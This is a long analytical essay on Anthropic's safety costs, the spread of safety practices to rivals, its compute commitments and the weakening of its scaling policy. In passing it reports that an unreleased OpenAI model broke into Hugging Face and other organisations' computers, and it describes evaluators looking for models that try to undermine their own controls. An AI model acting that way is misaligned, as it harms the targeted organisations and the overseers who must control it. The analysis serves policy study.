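Anthropic had long refused to sell Claude in China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese firms. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

If the figure was $300 million, it was about 6% of Anthropic's run rate when the ban took effect, a little over $5 billion. It is less than half of 1% of the October 2026 run rate, but that comparison understates the cost, since sales to Chinese-owned firms would presumably have grown along with other sales. At a constant 6% of the run rate, they would have reached nearly $5 billion a year.

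Whether this counts as a cost of safety depends on the reader's politics. Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so for him it does. Others see a trade restriction that pleases Washington and makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to copy Claude by training on its answers, which would help Anthropic commercially. OpenAI and Google do not offer their AI services in China either, so only extending the restriction to foreign subsidiaries put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

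The ban may also have cost less than Amodei says, because it is hard to enforce. If some of the customers who broke Anthropic's rules to copy Claude were Chinese, Anthropic still earned some of the money it says it gave up.

### The training delay of November 30, 2026

Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic would also hold back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

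The announcement went somewhat beyond what Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus a month earlier. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down on its own.

*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. So small an effect is plausible because a developer improves its models in many ways at once, and most of that work can continue while one training run waits. The chips that would have done the pretraining can also run experiments or serve customers. That capacity was valuable to Anthropic, which had recently paid a high price for $5 billion of it at short notice.

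The effect on sales could be larger or smaller than the effect on capabilities, but the same numbers give a rough range. Anthropic's run rate grew by about 14% in October. At that growth rate, if the whole business were six weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, its sales on any given day would be about 16% lower. If it were two or three days behind, they would be about 1% lower. The forecasters' estimate suggests that the actual loss is much nearer to 1%.

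Critics therefore see the delay as a gesture. If they are right about the two or three days, Anthropic lost little and could have gained a reputation for restraint. But a pause in releases has no fixed end, and it could become expensive if the filters prove hard to improve while OpenAI and Google keep selling new models. The pause does little to slow AI research, however, because Anthropic's staff can still use the unreleased models.

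### The rest of Amodei's list

Amodei's reply to Calvin contains nine decisions from the preceding year that he describes as "very costly to us commercially". Besides the biological filters, Mythos and the ban on Chinese customers, they are, as Mowshowitz summarises them:

- support for California's AI law, SB 53, and other state laws
- an essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- the clash with the Pentagon
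- support for controls on chip exports
- long published reports on the company's models and their risks
- a gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund

Four of these are political positions. They may have lost Anthropic friends and contracts, and Amodei notes that regulation was very unpopular when the company backed the California law. But nobody can say how many sales Anthropic loses by taking a position on export controls. The published reports take staff time and give critics material to use against the company. Companies in many industries accept both as a normal part of being large.

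The gift of stock is by far the largest cost and the easiest to value. At the close of the first day's trading, 5% of Anthropic was worth between $60 billion and $88 billion, depending on how one counts the shares. But the gift is almost no evidence about whether a careful company can compete, because the shareholders bear the cost by owning a slightly smaller share of the company, which keeps the same models, chips and customers. It does suggest that the people in charge want something besides money.

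Calvin points to chips, computing deals and automated research, and Amodei replies that those were ordinary business. Both can be right, because Anthropic has made sacrifices in peripheral parts of its business while spending as heavily as anyone on its central aim, building stronger models.

Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions came "at substantial cost". He does not believe any of them was a scheme, but he thinks Anthropic was forced into several of them, for reasons the public cannot always see. If so, a less conscientious company would have made some of the same decisions, and only the others count as sacrifices for safety.

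### A simple model of the tax and the premium

A small formula helps to show what these costs do and do not prove. Suppose a company spends a share *c* of its computing power on safety, loses a share *s* of its sales because of its precautions, and gains a share *p* in extra sales because people trust it. Compared with the same company without the precautions, its sales change by:

net effect = (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)(1 + *p*) − 1

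With illustrative values of 5% for the compute share, 2% for lost sales and 10% for the premium, the result is 0.95 × 0.98 × 1.10 − 1, a gain of 2.4%. If lost sales rise to 20% and nothing else changes, the result is a loss of 16.4%.

| Compute share | Lost sales | Effect with no premium | Effect with a 10% premium | Premium needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | −6.9% | +2.4% | 7.4% |
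| 5% | 6% | −10.7% | −1.8% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 20% | −24.0% | −16.4% | 31.6% |

The middle row uses the share of revenue that came from customers who broke Anthropic's rules. It shows roughly what would happen if the company closed all those accounts and didn't replace them.

The formula makes several assumptions that are not quite true. It assumes that 5% less computing power means 5% fewer sales. That is reasonable for a company that cannot get enough chips to serve its customers, but it overstates the loss when the computing power is used for research, where the last 5% usually adds less than the rest. It may understate the loss if customers switch to whichever model is slightly better, because a company could lose many sales by lagging a little. The formula also assumes that the three numbers are independent, but a company that dropped its precautions might lose its premium as well. Finally,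 it covers a single period, while a company that falls behind this year may have less money to catch up next year.

Any premium that Anthropic earns for safety is the hardest number to find. Its sales records show no clear sign of one as large as 10%, and Anthropic does not always claim one. On the web page that presents Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, Daniela Amodei writes that building safe and trustworthy AI "isn't a niche concern or a competitive differentiator". She means that everybody should do it, which is a good principle, but companies can't charge a premium for a precaution they all take.

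The costs of safety are easier to bound than any premium it earns. Safety took about 6% of research computing, and the newest filters add about 1% to the cost of serving a request. The Mythos delay and the lost biology customers together plausibly cost a few percent of sales, and the ban on Chinese-owned firms might add several percent more. If safety earned no premium at all, Anthropic would be perhaps 10% to 15% smaller than it could have been. That is a lot of money, but it would not keep Anthropic from leading the industry when its revenue has grown more than tenfold in a year.

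Anthropic has paid something for safety, probably more than its harshest critics allow. But a company growing this fast can absorb a 10% cost in about a month. Its success shows that a developer can afford precautions of about that size during a boom. It does not show that a developer could afford to lose a fifth of its sales, which would take a premium of nearly a third to recover, or to stop training for a year while its rivals continued. Precautions that costly would matter most if a model turned out to be dangerous, and Anthropic has not yet had to pay for one.

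## What rivals learned from Anthropic's success

Other AI companies could draw two lessons from Anthropic's sales. The first is that a developer can afford precautions, and the second is that frontier AI earns far more than most people expected, so moving quickly is profitable. The imitation claim is true only if the first lesson has changed rivals' behaviour, and critics say the second has changed it more. Theorists had modelled the choice between safety and speed before Anthropic existed, and their models help show how a rival would respond to each lesson.

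### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins without any precautions is certain to cause one.

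A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each of the *n* teams then chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

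Now suppose that everybody knows every team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake when *s* is at most Δ/*e*, and the leader sets its safety at that level. With full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster if its lead is 0.3, and a 90% chance if its lead is 0.1.

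The table shows the overall chance of disaster, calculated from these formulas, when µ = 1. At that value, a team gains as much from dropping every precaution as from going from the worst possible capability to the best.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, capabilities known to all | 67% | 83% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
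| Half enmity, capabilities known to all | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the danger, and so, less obviously, does more information. But extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

In this model, Amodei's existence claim can be read as a claim about µ. If rivals used to think that skimping on safety gained them a lot of speed, and Anthropic's record shows that it gains them little, they should act as though µ were higher and take more care. This is probably the best theoretical case for the race to the top.

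Anthropic's success also affects the other terms in the model, mostly for the worse. Anthropic was itself an extra team in 2021, and its growth has made it easier for others to raise money. A close rival is worse for safety than a distant one, and the investment that follows a success helps those behind catch up. Every team can also see roughly where it stands from benchmarks, monthly run rates and a prospectus. Amodei thinks a leader raises the others' safety standards. In the model, followers copy nothing, and a lead helps safety only by giving the leader room to be careful.

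However, the model has a single finish line and no customers, recruits or regulators, so it leaves out every channel through which Amodei expects good practice to spread. It does describe the pressure those channels have to overcome.

### When careful companies can trust each other

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each has a reason to cut corners. It allows that the race may have no end, with companies trying to stay ahead year after year. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI at the time, and Askell later joined Anthropic.

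In the simplest version there are two companies, and each can develop AI responsibly or not. The first company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only its rival is careful, and *d* if neither is. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful itself when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

This condition is easier to satisfy if the company trusts its rival more (a higher *p*), gains more from shared caution (*a*), loses less by being careful alone (*b*), gains less by cheating on a careful rival (*c*), or suffers more when everyone is careless (*d*).

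Anthropic's success plausibly raised *b*, because it showed that a company can take precautions its rivals may not match and still thrive. It plausibly raised *c* too, because the customers a less careful company might win are now worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Some invented pay-offs show how these two effects can cancel out.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Trust needed before caution pays |
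|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the success | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | above 50% |
| Being careful alone looks survivable | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | above 33% |
| The careful company's customers also look worth taking | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | above 50% |

If *c* rose to 4.5, no amount of trust would be enough.

Customers can improve all these pay-offs by paying more for safe products and less for unsafe ones. But Askell and colleagues warn that this works badly when customers cannot judge how safe a product is, or when the harm would fall on somebody else. Both conditions apply to catastrophic risk, and there is little sign that customers have paid Anthropic extra for protecting other people. Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close, as do Armstrong and colleagues.

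If these models are roughly right, rivals should adopt safety practices that are cheap or required, decide on expensive ones based on what others do, and compete hard for Anthropic's customers.

### Who went first

The order in which companies adopted these practices is only weak evidence of who influenced whom, but it does rule out some explanations. Rivals adopted some of the practices in the table before Anthropic did, so they can't have learned those from its success.

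| Practice | First | Next | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frontier safety policy | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | AI summits in Britain and Seoul |
| Separate framework for legal compliance | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2026 | Californian and EU rules |
| Training held back on safety grounds, 2026 | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, November | Attack on Hugging Face |
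| Promise to embed outside evaluators | Anthropic, September 12, 2026 | OpenAI, the same day | Calls in Congress for a crackdown |
| Product for large organisations | OpenAI, August 2023 | Anthropic, September 2024 | Demand from businesses |
| Coding agent | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, spring 2025; Google, June 2025 | Models good enough for long tasks |

### Safety policies

Amodei's favourite example is the spread of policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, though international commitments explain a good part of that spread. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. By March 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its policy to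 May 17, 2024, days before the summit opened.

Anthropic's rivals differ in whether they credit it as an influence on their safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* traces the idea of a responsible scaling policy to METR and does not mention Anthropic. A footnote to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists Anthropic's policy as an influence, along with documents from METR, OpenAI, the British government and an industry body.

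Anthropic appears to have moved first, helped set the form of these documents, and probably led some companies to write theirs sooner. Most of the companies would have had to write something by now anyway. Anthropic's sales were still small when the first rivals followed, so commercial success was not what persuaded them.

The newer compliance documents appeared after Anthropic had become rich. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of a Californian law and a European code of practice, and it keeps its older Preparedness Framework for anything beyond them. Nathan Calvin counted the same split between a legal minimum and a fuller policy among Anthropic's failings. Google DeepMind also lists Anthropic's compliance document among its influences. If these companies were imitating Anthropic, they were copying something safety advocates dislike. But the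 law is the simpler explanation, since each company needed a document to satisfy it.

Anthropic had even less influence on published risk reports. OpenAI issued a long account of GPT-4's dangers in March 2023, six months before Anthropic had a scaling policy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a second kind of report, on whether the company's safeguards work. Both kinds go to an internal safety group that advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end the leaders' power to override that group.

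### Permission to relax

The theory predicts that companies will protect themselves against being the only careful one, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both written such protection into their policies.

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and it would publicly admit the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

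When one of its models could help someone cause severe harm, Google DeepMind's ordinary risk assessment includes what other public models can do and how well their makers guard them. The company reasons that if similar models are available with few safeguards, releasing one more adds little risk, but it does not apply this reasoning to models that can automate AI research. It can also accept weaker protection against theft of a model if that protection matches what others give to similar models.

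The reasoning is sound for one company at one moment, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer reasons like this, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, and each can truthfully say that its own contribution was small. OpenAI's conditions limit this decline, since a company that always stays more protective than the worst developer cannot itself become the worst, but its safeguards can still weaken a great deal if the worst developer's are poor enough.

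Google DeepMind writes that some precautions are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them. If that is right, one careful company's commercial success can show that it could afford those precautions, but not that they work.

### Precautions that followed an accident

The most demanding precautions any rival took in 2026 were OpenAI's, and they followed its own failures. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Many research projects involving Astra, its next model, stayed frozen until they could meet a tougher security standard. New monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI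 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, which is close to the increase from Anthropic's first misuse filters.

OpenAI gave two reasons for delaying training. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, and Astra seemed likely to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework. The company said it was not merely reacting to the break-in. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. Neither reason concerns Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic announced its own training delay more than three months later, so if either company copied the other's delay, it was Anthropic.

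There is still an indirect case for Anthropic's influence. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. A type of policy that Anthropic was first to publish therefore put pressure on a rival at a commercially bad time. This is the best evidence so far that such policies can affect what companies do. But OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework just as its top thresholds started to apply. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

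Rivals may also have copied Anthropic's filters against misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a system that isolates and monitors models before release and blocks dangerous requests afterward. Anthropic's published work on cheap filters may have helped, since a rival would gladly borrow a design that adds 1% to the cost of serving a request. But every large provider has needed some way to block abuse since chatbots became popular, so OpenAI would have wanted one without Anthropic's example.

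### September 12, 2026

The clearest case of rivals responding to Anthropic took place in a single day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay on pacing at 10 a.m. and that an hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed "to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

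It is unlikely that all three would have chosen that Saturday without Amodei's essay. They may have taken up his idea because Anthropic was winning, but there are at least three other explanations.

First, the idea was already popular with their staff. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. A chief executive who agreed with Amodei in September was also agreeing with employees he could not easily replace. This resembles Amodei's recruitment mechanism, except that the pressure came from employees across the industry.

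Second, the companies had reason to fear Congress. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members were pressing the House Speaker to stay in session and act on AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

Third, OpenAI had reached part of its position before the essay appeared. Altman told Fortune on the Friday, a day earlier, that the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI had just come through the Hugging Face affair, which gave it its own reason to take that position.

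A company can also endorse a slowdown without slowing down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise regard their endorsement as an attempt at "regulatory capture" or electioneering. His motives were hardly neutral, but the test was reasonable.

### From a promise to a pilot

According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Altman responded to Anthropic by pledging that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI then named four partners on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

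OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are narrower than its pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access". The team will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo also secured the right to disclose the limits on its work, which matters because an outside evaluation is not much use if the evaluators cannot say what they were kept from seeing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review one set of OpenAI's internal tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

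Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If Anthropic's example had set the standard, OpenAI would probably have compared the pilot with Anthropic's offer rather than with the Accord, which is easier to meet.

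The pilot is still some evidence for the imitation claim, and probably the best available. Anthropic proposed something specific, its main rival promised the same within hours, and two months later evaluators had signed contracts. The result was smaller than the proposal, as we would expect from Askell and colleagues' reasoning when a practice is costly and nobody can punish a company for doing less.

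### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House on September 29, 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it refers only vaguely to future laws.

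Amodei may have influenced the pact. Seventeen days after he proposed outside evaluators, six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to them in principle. But the pact might have included them anyway, because Trump wanted an answer to an alarming run of safety failures and outside auditing is what most governments would think of first. Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

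Askell and colleagues describe two older schemes that suggest how much to expect from the Accord. American nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry body, and the chemical industry runs a programme called Responsible Care. Experts generally think the nuclear scheme has worked better. One likely reason is that its industry body has an agreement with the government regulator, which can monitor it and impose real penalties. The Accord is much closer to the chemical scheme, because a signatory that ignores it risks little beyond embarrassment.

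### Coding agents, business customers and money

Rivals already knew that businesses and programmers would pay for AI before Anthropic succeeded. OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT for large companies a year before Anthropic did the same with Claude. An OpenAI model called Codex powered the first GitHub Copilot in 2021, when Anthropic was a few months old. OpenAI released a coding agent, also named Codex, within about three months of Claude Code's appearance, and Google released one soon afterwards. Neither company could have built its agent from scratch that quickly. AI companies could all see that models had become good enough for long tasks.

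Anthropic's success made the market more valuable and put Anthropic in the lead. Several things OpenAI did in 2026 make sense as a response. It restated its revenue for investors using Anthropic's method, sold capable models at low prices, and by September was adding business customers faster than Anthropic. This was ordinary competition that benefited customers, and a rival would have done the same if it were losing the market to a company with no interest in safety.

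The Accord interfered little with business on the day it was signed. While the signatories were promising restraint in Washington, OpenAI was holding its developer conference, where it launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Basu also points to a New York Times report, published that day, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion.

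But OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's listing. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was more cautious than Anthropic on this point, though waiting was only a small disadvantage if private investors would supply the money instead.

The employees who signed the July statement said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they blamed no one in particular. If Anthropic's success pushed any one company to move faster, it was most likely OpenAI, which competes for the same customers and lost its revenue lead to Anthropic in 2026.

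Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread, and this record allows a rough comparison. Two large rivals had coding agents within about four months of Claude Code. The first two rivals to publish safety policies took three months and eight months, and it took about a year and a half, with a summit in between, for the total to reach twelve companies. If anything, this comparison overstates how fast safety practices spread, because a rival's coding agent has to work nearly as well as Claude Code or programmers will ignore it, while a safety policy counts as published whatever it contains.

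## What growth has done to Anthropic's own commitments

Critics say that success has changed Anthropic as well as its rivals. They argue that Anthropic could once have afforded to stop, but now owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity and has new shareholders who paid a price that assumes years of growth. It is possible to estimate roughly how much room Anthropic has left to slow down, but it is harder to tell whether money was the reason it weakened its best-known safety promise in February 2026.

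### How much Anthropic owes for computing

Anthropic relies on outside suppliers for its computing power and signs contracts that oblige it to pay them for capacity in future years. Published totals for these contracts range from $475 billion to $901 billion, although all of them come from versions of the same prospectus.

The first widely circulated figure for Anthropic's spending commitments was at least $518 billion over ten years. It covered six partners and came from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic must pay most of that sum whether or not it uses the capacity, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026).

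The public prospectus of October 26 described the separate deals but left the total blank, so others estimated it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Forlini (2026) gave a figure in the title of *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. An investor quoted by Fried put the total at $637 billion, and Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion.

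Anthropic filled in the blank with $895.4 billion on November 2 and raised the figure to $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The November totals are larger than September's mainly because they include leases as well as purchases, payments as late as 2045, and deals that Anthropic signed after September 30. Anthropic also kept signing new contracts. Its commitment to Google's cloud alone grew by $6.8 billion between the October filing and the first amendment, according to Rijo.

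Anthropic may not pay all of it. About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total comes from contracts that one side can still end, or that begin only if, for example, the supplier finances and builds the facility, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). That leaves about $682 billion that looks firm.

### Whether the contracts force Anthropic to grow

Anthropic's suppliers have long contracts, but many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. According to Kahn, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future service at the end of June. That is 15% of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for computing in the year from September 30. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, and such deals would narrow the gap.

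Few customers have left so far, though they are free to. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. But Anthropic tells investors that the contracts require growth: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". This is the best evidence that success has tied the company to growth, because Anthropic's lawyers wrote it and didn't have to put it so strongly.

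The payment schedule allows a rough estimate of how much growth that means. Anthropic expects to pay $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030. After the first year's $70.7 billion, that leaves about $381 billion for the next 39 months, or $117 billion a year. Anthropic's other costs were about $21 billion a year in the first nine months of 2026, and it had about $210 billion in cash after the listing. The estimate assumes that other costs stay flat and that Anthropic honours every contract and buys no additional capacity.

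| Annual sales from now on | Yearly shortfall from late 2027 | Effect on cash |
|---|---|---|
| $138 billion (70% above October's run rate) | None | Anthropic pays its way |
| $81 billion (no growth) | $57 billion | Nearly all gone by the end of 2030 |
| $61 billion (a quarter lower) | $77 billion | All gone by early 2030 |

Growth of 70% would be remarkable for most large companies, but Anthropic's run rate grew by slightly more than that between late May and the end of October. Even with no growth, the company could pay its bills for about four years. The table probably makes Anthropic's finances look better than they are, because a growing company hires more people and AI prices keep falling. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic will need more capacity than it has ordered. But the company could reduce what it owes by cancelling some of the cancellable contracts.

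Critics are right that Anthropic needs to grow, but it does not need to grow nearly as fast as it has. The greater danger is that sales might fall. If its models fell well behind, customers on short contracts could leave within weeks, while Anthropic's own payments would continue for years. This gives the company a strong reason not to slow down unless its rivals do too.

### The price of a pause

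Fried reports that Anthropic expects its payments to SpaceX, one of its computing suppliers, to reach $3.1 billion a month, up from $1.25 billion in the spring. Six weeks at the higher rate would cost about $4.3 billion (3.1 × 12 ÷ 52 × 6), more than half of Anthropic's October sales.

Anthropic would lose the full $4.3 billion only if the chips stood idle. If it delayed a training run, it could use them to serve customers or run smaller experiments. It has plenty of capacity to shift, since it spent several times as much on computing for research as on serving customers in the first half of 2026. A delay could even save money when capacity is scarce. In the third quarter, Anthropic rented so much expensive short-term capacity that its compute gross margin, the share of revenue left after computing costs, fell from 52% to 42%. Chips freed from training could have replaced some of those rentals.

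For a longer pause, Anthropic could leave the SpaceX deal, which either side can end on 90 days' notice. The notice period would cost about $9 billion at the expected rate. Most of Anthropic's other commitments seem to have no such exit. Customers would also have to want all the capacity that a long pause freed, even as the models aged. On these numbers, a six-week pause would be cheap, but Anthropic might not be able to afford a pause of two years.

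A company that slowed to a safer pace could stay solvent for years and still disappoint its shareholders. Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures, the source of the $637 billion figure, has calculated that Anthropic would need to grow by 50% to be worth $2 trillion. Shareholders could not easily use their votes against a company that slowed down, but they could sell their shares, which would make its employees poorer and recruiting harder.

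### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised that if a model could do certain dangerous things, the company would apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer quotes the company's original explanation that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when models advance faster than the safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also treats this as a commitment to pause.

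By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explicitly required any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, the strictest set then defined in detail, to have them or a stopgap that gave the same assurance. If neither was possible, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model from use, or to delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it could not keep them safe from theft. If a model still in training proved as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, the company wrote, "we will pause training" until that security was in place.

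Even in this version, Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. OpenAI gave itself similar permission to relax its requirements in April 2025.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole scheme with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

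| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models outrun its safeguards | Pause training until the safeguards are ready | Publish the risks and explain whether the benefits justify going on |
| A rival is close and less careful | May lower its own requirements | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Same pause as in any other case | Delay as needed, for as long as the lead lasts |
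| Every rival with such a model is careful | Same pause as in any other case | Match or exceed the rivals, delaying if necessary |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrow situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon build such a model is careful, so the promise doesn't apply if even one is careless. Neither promise applies when Anthropic has one careful rival and one careless rival close behind, which is how it tends to describe its industry.

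Anthropic's promise to delay for safety if it has a clear lead follows the same logic as the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The promise also limits what Amodei can claim for being in front, because the policy no longer requires Anthropic to delay once its lead is gone.

Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must state when it thinks a model's risks are high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the comparison with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Previously, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could decide and then inform the board and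 the Trust.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments" and grades itself on. It has met some of them, including one to build an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident of succeeding when it set that goal in February, but it finished in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). This was real work on a hard problem, but failure would only have embarrassed Anthropic somewhat, whereas missing the old requirements would have stopped its training.

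### Anthropic's reasons

In the post that introduced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved blurry. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research institute RAND had called the strictest level of security against theft "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

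Anthropic's reasoning behind these was that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen".

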